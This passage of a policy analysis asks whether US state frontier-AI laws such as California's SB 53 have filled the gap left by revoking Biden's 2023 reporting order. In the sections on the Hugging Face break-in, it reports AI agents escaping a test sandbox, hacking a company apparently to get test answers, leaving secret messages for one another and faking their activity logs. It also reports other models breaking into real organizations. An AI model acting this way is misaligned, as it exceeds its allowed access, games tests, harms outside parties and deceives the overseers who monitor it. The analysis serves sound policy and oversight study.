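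California's legislators said they were building on what companies already did. A finding in SB 53 states that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the creation and publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats the finding almost word for word. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told senators that the requirement to publish and follow safety protocols was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made." It did not name the commitments but most likely meant those made in Seoul.

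SB 53 does not require the strongest commitment made in Seoul, which was to hold back a dangerous model. A company can leave that commitment out of its published framework, but if it includes it, the law requires the company to comply. The Seoul commitments were not legally binding.

The companies' policies also had some connection to Biden. In July 2023, three months before the order, his White House persuaded seven companies to make voluntary commitments to have their models red-teamed before release, protect "unreleased model weights," and publish reports on the abilities and limitations of major new models. SB 53 also requires frameworks to cover the security of "unreleased model weights." So the order and the state laws may both draw on those commitments, in addition to being linked directly by the compute threshold.

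The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an unlikely source for SB 53 because of its timing, though it resembles the bill even more closely. Developers that sign the code write a safety framework, report on each model before release, and report serious incidents. The EU published the final code on July 10, 2025, the same week that Wiener added similar duties to SB 53. His staff could have read the drafts, which had been public since November 2024, but by then SB 1047 had already included a safety protocol and incident reports.

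The EU's code gives signatories five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, which California requires companies to report only if someone is hurt. The EU also has a rule similar to Biden's advance notice requirement. Under the AI Act, a company that plans to sell a model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations. If Larkspur planned to sell there, it would probably have to tell the Commission about its training run before telling California or federal officials.

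### Where the other duties began

In this line of bills, incident reporting first appeared in SB 1047, which set a 72-hour deadline. The New York and Illinois measures and the FRONTIER Act have the same deadline. The requirement did not come from company policies, which were mainly about what a company would do internally.

After the veto, the working group gave incident reporting a new justification by calling for an "adverse event reporting system." The term is familiar from drug safety, where manufacturers must pass on reports of harmful side effects. The Secure AI Project presented SB 53's incident reports and whistleblower protections as direct applications of the working group's advice.

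The same letter credits the working group for the requirements that frameworks cover internal use and cybersecurity. It traces other elements to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. MultiState was surprised by how closely the group's principles resembled SB 1047, since one of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against that bill. The group may therefore have contributed more by making Wiener's ideas respectable than by supplying new ones.

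The audit requirement also dates back to SB 1047 and came to Illinois through early versions of the RAISE Act and SB 53. The registration requirement started later, in the early 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act. Its rule on who must be listed as an owner looks more like business licensing than AI policy, which fits an office inside a department that supervises banks.

The quarterly summaries of internal risk follow the same schedule as the notices in Commerce's 2024 draft rule. Companies do so much of their reporting by quarter that this is only weak evidence that the schedule was borrowed from the draft.

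### Why plans, clusters and cloud customers fell away

These duties ended at the federal level when Trump revoked the order, but the revocation does not explain why no state adopted them.

State legislators considered similar requirements. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 ended its rule on identifying large computing customers, although that rule was not among his main objections. The first version of the RAISE Act would have given New York advance notice of a newcomer's first training run and yearly figures for spending on computing power, but both provisions were gone by June 2025.

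The reasons on record are too general to settle the matter. The floor analysis calls SB 53 a "narrower, transparency-focused approach" than its predecessor. In her signing memorandum, Hochul justified rewriting the RAISE Act by objecting to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But legislators had removed the advance notice six months before she wrote that, so her objection cannot be why they removed it.

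SB 53 probably omits duties to report training plans and computing clusters because California built the law from what companies already did and what the working group had recommended. The Secure AI Project listed four recommendations that SB 53 put into effect: openness about risks and precautions, openness about tests before release, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. None of these covers training plans or clusters. Companies also did not publish their training plans or the capacity of their data centers, so adding those duties would have undercut the sponsors' argument that the bill asked for little beyond voluntary practice.

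Limits on state power may partly explain why the states dropped the duties to report training plans, computing clusters and foreign cloud customers. The explanation is strongest for foreign cloud customers, because Biden's provision relied on emergency powers over foreign dealings that belong to the president. It is weaker for plans and clusters. Many large clusters are outside California, and a state has less use than the Pentagon for a list of who can train the next big model, but Wiener and Gounardes both tried to get some of this information, so they evidently thought a state could ask for it.

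Secrecy is another possible reason SB 53 doesn't require developers to report training plans, although the plans could have gone through the confidential channel the law already has for summaries of internal risk. A developer would fight any law that made it publish the date and size of its next training run.

The FRONTIER Act is the best test of these explanations, because Congress has none of the states' limitations. Its sponsors could have restored all three duties and had the reports sent to Commerce in confidence, as Biden did, but they restored none. They may have assumed that Commerce could still send out a survey under the Defense Production Act, but the summary from Lori Trahan's office does not suggest this. More probably, they based the bill on the state laws and so left out the same duties.

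## Has state law filled the federal gap? Evidence from 2026

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026, so nearly all the evidence comes from its first year. The largest developers published safety frameworks, and a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating its own. Then OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and state officials said the law did not require a report.

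### What the companies published

Two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced a framework written for the law in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control of a model, and the company's response to an incident.

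The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026. The institute thought these frameworks had "weak teeth." Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear account of who makes decisions.

SB 53 only partly explains the new documents. The institute linked them to approaching deadlines in Europe as well as the United States, and companies had been publishing such policies since September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve companies with such policies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that only modest state measures that mirror industry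 practice became law.

The law's main addition was a duty to follow the published framework. It is hard to judge how effective that duty is because what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear," according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Companies can also weaken their promises under SB 53, as long as they publish and justify any material change to their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or abandoned pledges to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Because the frameworks are public, researchers can look for unannounced changes, the subject of *Silent Revision* (2026).

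Some developers now keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework they use to comply with the law. TensorFeed, a small AI news site, reported that Anthropic treats its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses its new framework to meet its legal obligations. The site also reported that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. A company with two documents could loosen the voluntary one without changing the one the state can enforce.

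That separation might not hold up in court. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks," and both documents arguably fit that definition. Even if the voluntary policy doesn't count as a framework, the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would cover it.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

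OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

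The framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, although the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

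The dispute shows how hard it may be to enforce a framework that the company wrote itself. A judge would have to decide what OpenAI meant, with no state standard to apply instead. The law's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI's good faith would not settle the dispute. If the safety report changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI also had to publish a modified framework and justify the change.

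But the Midas Project could make its case by comparing public documents, which no outside group could have done with the confidential reports under the 2023 order. OpenAI had published similar documents before SB 53, but a mismatch between them could then only embarrass the company.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding for or against OpenAI appears to have followed.

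### Investigations under other laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had been building up his office's AI expertise. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) described his plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists." In February 2026 he was setting up an AI accountability program (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualized images made by its chatbot, Grok, but that case was not about catastrophic risk.

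In September, Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He said he was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on a Politico report. That list did not include SB 53. Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement from its 2025 restructuring, which requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

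No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public in 2026. Companies may have complied, violations may have been hard to detect, or Bonta may have found his older powers easier to use.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the reporting deadline

For an internal hacking test, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test.

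The dates below come from Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| July 9–13 | The agents carry out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet and get inside Hugging Face's servers |
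| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent broke in |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 10 | California officials testify about the incident |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish their findings |
| September | Bonta announces his investigation |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, KQED reported. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 28 if OpenAI had made the connection as early as July 13, or on August 5 if it had done so on July 21. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before either date, so a shorter deadline would have changed little.

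The activity in May matters more because only a report on it could have arrived early enough to help. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that OpenAI had detected similar misbehavior in the weeks before the attack and had not fixed the problem in time. If that misbehavior had been reportable, even a discovery on May 31 would have led to a report by June 15, more than three weeks before July 9, though officials might not have acted on it.

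### Was it a critical safety incident?

Nobody was hurt, so the break-in could count only under the clause on models that deceive their developers to get around controls or monitoring. California, New York and Illinois word that clause identically.

Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the break-in met every part of it, because it was unclear from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later investigated and largely answered that question. According to Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsified logs are strong evidence of deception aimed at a developer's monitoring.

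The law's exception for tests probably would not have excused OpenAI, because it covers evaluations designed to provoke deception and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. KQED described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The hardest question is whether the incident involved catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries was far removed from the mass casualties or $1 billion in losses that the law describes. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and the deception clause requires only a material increase in the risk. A model escaping its sandbox and breaking into a stranger's servers is reasonable evidence of such an increase. The incident was arguably reportable,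 though a company could have read the clause as not requiring a report.

That uncertainty is itself a flaw, because a developer must work out whether a model was deceptive and how much the danger has grown before it knows whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports are meant to provide this information, so the law should not require a company to have it before reporting.

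### What California received

Snow testified at a joint legislative hearing on August 10, about two weeks before METR published its findings. He said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. Snow answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but did not say yes or no.

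He had already told legislators that the state knew about these incidents from voluntary public disclosures, so OpenAI had very likely filed no report under SB 53 by that date.

State officials may have overlooked the law's deception clause, the only one that could have applied. When Bauer-Kahan listed the law's requirements, she mentioned computing power, spending, deaths and injuries, and $1 billion in damage, but not deception. The committee's background paper also left it out, describing the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That is true, but it does not explain why SB 53 did not cover this incident.

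Bauer-Kahan also said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. One reason is that incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk are exempt from public records requests. The office's first annual report on incidents, due from January 1, 2027, may show whether it has received any incident reports. But the law does not require the annual report to cover the quarterly summaries, so the public may still not learn whether developers send them.

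The office was still preparing its own response seven months after the law took effect. Snow said the office had briefed developers on their reporting duties after the incidents and was writing standard procedures for handling them.

Other incidents went unreported under SB 53, according to Mission Local. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations. An Anthropic representative told the hearing that one model involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about non-frontier models. Meta also disclosed an incident. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed.

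These cases are mixed evidence for relying on companies to volunteer the information. Anthropic disclosed incidents that it might have kept quiet. But OpenAI disclosed its role only after the victim had announced the attack, Anthropic checked for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the German case took about four months to become public.

The incident changed some positions on the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* and Fortune (2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong. By September he was arguing that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that he joined legislators from New York and Illinois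 that month in asking the leading companies for a voluntary safety pact. The request suggests that the legislators did not think the existing laws were enough.

### What the 2023 order would have revealed

The order did not separately require developers to report incidents, so OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in to Commerce as an incident. The reports the order did require would have been useful mainly for the information they gave Commerce before the break-in.

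If Commerce had finalized its 2024 draft rule and OpenAI's unreleased model had exceeded the compute threshold, the department would probably have known about the training run and the cluster. It would also have had the results of earlier hacking tests. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, federal officials would have had a short list of companies to call.

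The reports would have been too slow to reveal the attack itself. OpenAI's next quarterly notice would have been due on July 15, two days after the attack ended. Commerce would then have sent questions, and OpenAI would have had 30 days to answer, so its account might have arrived in mid-August, weeks after it told the public on July 21.

Commerce might not have learned of the May warning signs in time either. The order required companies to report how they protected their training and model weights, mostly from outsiders, not how well they contained their own models during tests. Commerce had reserved the right to ask about other safety matters, and a general question about unexpected behavior could have revealed the problem. But answers to its spring questions would have been due around mid-May, perhaps before OpenAI noticed anything, and the next round would have come after the attack.

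### The limits of state capacity

States can force companies to publish documents, fine the large ones, protect employees and investigate. Bonta's investigation may go further than the outside reviews by METR and Redwood, which OpenAI limited to events between June 26 and July 13. Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

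Employees are another possible source of information. Starting January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized information about whistleblower complaints under SB 53, which should give the first indication of whether anyone is making them.

States can also act together. In June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). The subpoena did not rest on SB 53, but it shows that general state powers can reach across most of the country.

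Officials learn little from incident reports under SB 53, because the law requires not much more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would want to know about the break-in, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and when it planned to resume testing. A company could omit nearly all of this and still comply.

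California could in principle have learned about the unreleased model from the quarterly summaries before July. They summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so their value depends on how seriously the company assesses that risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that, without minimum requirements, such a rule can reward companies for doing fewer or weaker assessments. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on what developers should include. They propose that developers describe a model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safeguards around it, and who is responsible for it. California's emergency office has no general power to require this, but New York's new office might.

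Unlike New York, California may also be unable to share the summaries with the federal government. SB 53 lets the state share incident reports and whistleblower complaints, but it does not list the summaries. Federal security agencies would want to see a summary describing an unreleased model with dangerous hacking capabilities.

California does have some connections to those agencies through its cybersecurity center, which is housed in Snow's division and works with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency, CISA. But SB 53 creates no channel for classified information, and a state cannot gather foreign intelligence to find out whether another government has stolen a model. Arnold and Llerena argue that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security questions.

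The cybersecurity center's main job is to protect the state from attacks, and the companies it oversees help with that. At the hearing, OpenAI said it had offered several states up to $1 million in credits for its models, and Anthropic described a program of credits and training for state and local governments. This help could make the state more reluctant to confront the companies.

State reporting laws mostly don't reach foreign developers. An expert from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the hearing that Chinese laboratories make four of the five leading open-weight models. Biden's order could not have made those laboratories report their tests either. However, the cloud rule it asked Commerce to propose could have shown when foreign customers trained large models on American machines.

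Keith reported that at the December panel on state AI laws, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether federal agencies had the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

### The case that states have filled the gap

Supporters of the state laws can point out that the federal government sent only one confidential survey and that the quarterly reports never began. California now has permanent duties for developers, public safety frameworks from five major developers, and protection for safety staff who speak up. Companies also have little reason to write a different safety framework for customers elsewhere, so in practice California's publication rules reach the whole country.

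The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is the best evidence for this view, because outsiders used published documents to hold a company to its commitments. Openness also helped after the break-in. Arnold and Llerena noted that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, quickly identified the important unanswered questions, which a confidential report to Commerce would not have allowed. But OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, so the incident is better evidence for publicity in general than for SB 53.

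### The case that they have not

The federal government required the reports so that national security officials would know who was building the most powerful models, and where. No state requires notice of training plans or computing clusters, and publishing more frameworks will not give officials that information.

Critics of the state laws often cite the break-in, and it does show that the laws define an incident too narrowly or too unclearly. The New York and Illinois laws will not fix this when they take effect, because they use the same definition. The break-in is weaker evidence that the country lost something when Trump revoked Biden's order, since the reports that order required probably would not have prevented the attack or revealed it sooner.

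The critics have the stronger case. California has given the public something Biden's order never offered, but it has not replaced the information Commerce was supposed to receive.

### Does voluntary federal access make up the difference?

One could still argue that the missing reports no longer matter, because federal officials got some information without a reporting law. Federal testers can now run some models themselves under voluntary agreements. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had told law enforcement and other authorities about the break-in. At the August hearing, its representative said it was also sharing lessons about safe testing with the American and British AI institutes.

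The July break-in is not a fair test of Trump's 30-day review, because agencies had until August to design the review. But it does expose a limit of that approach: the review takes place shortly before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, while the danger in July arose inside OpenAI's own testing environment. The Congressional Research Service observed that federal policy has shifted from the safety of AI systems toward security, such as protecting them from outside attackers, but in July the AI systems themselves were the attackers.

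Voluntary disclosure also puts candid companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, they invite more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. The five developers with federal testing agreements may well cooperate, but officials cannot tell from another company's silence whether it had no incidents or chose not to report them. Voluntary access can replace, and perhaps improve on, some of the test results in the 2023 reports, but it does not replace a duty that applies to every developer.

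Congress may get more details by asking for them. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats have said their oversight agenda for 2027 will include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A general federal law seems likely to take longer. At the December panel, Butler did not expect one within a year, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, was not confident that Congress could pass one by then.
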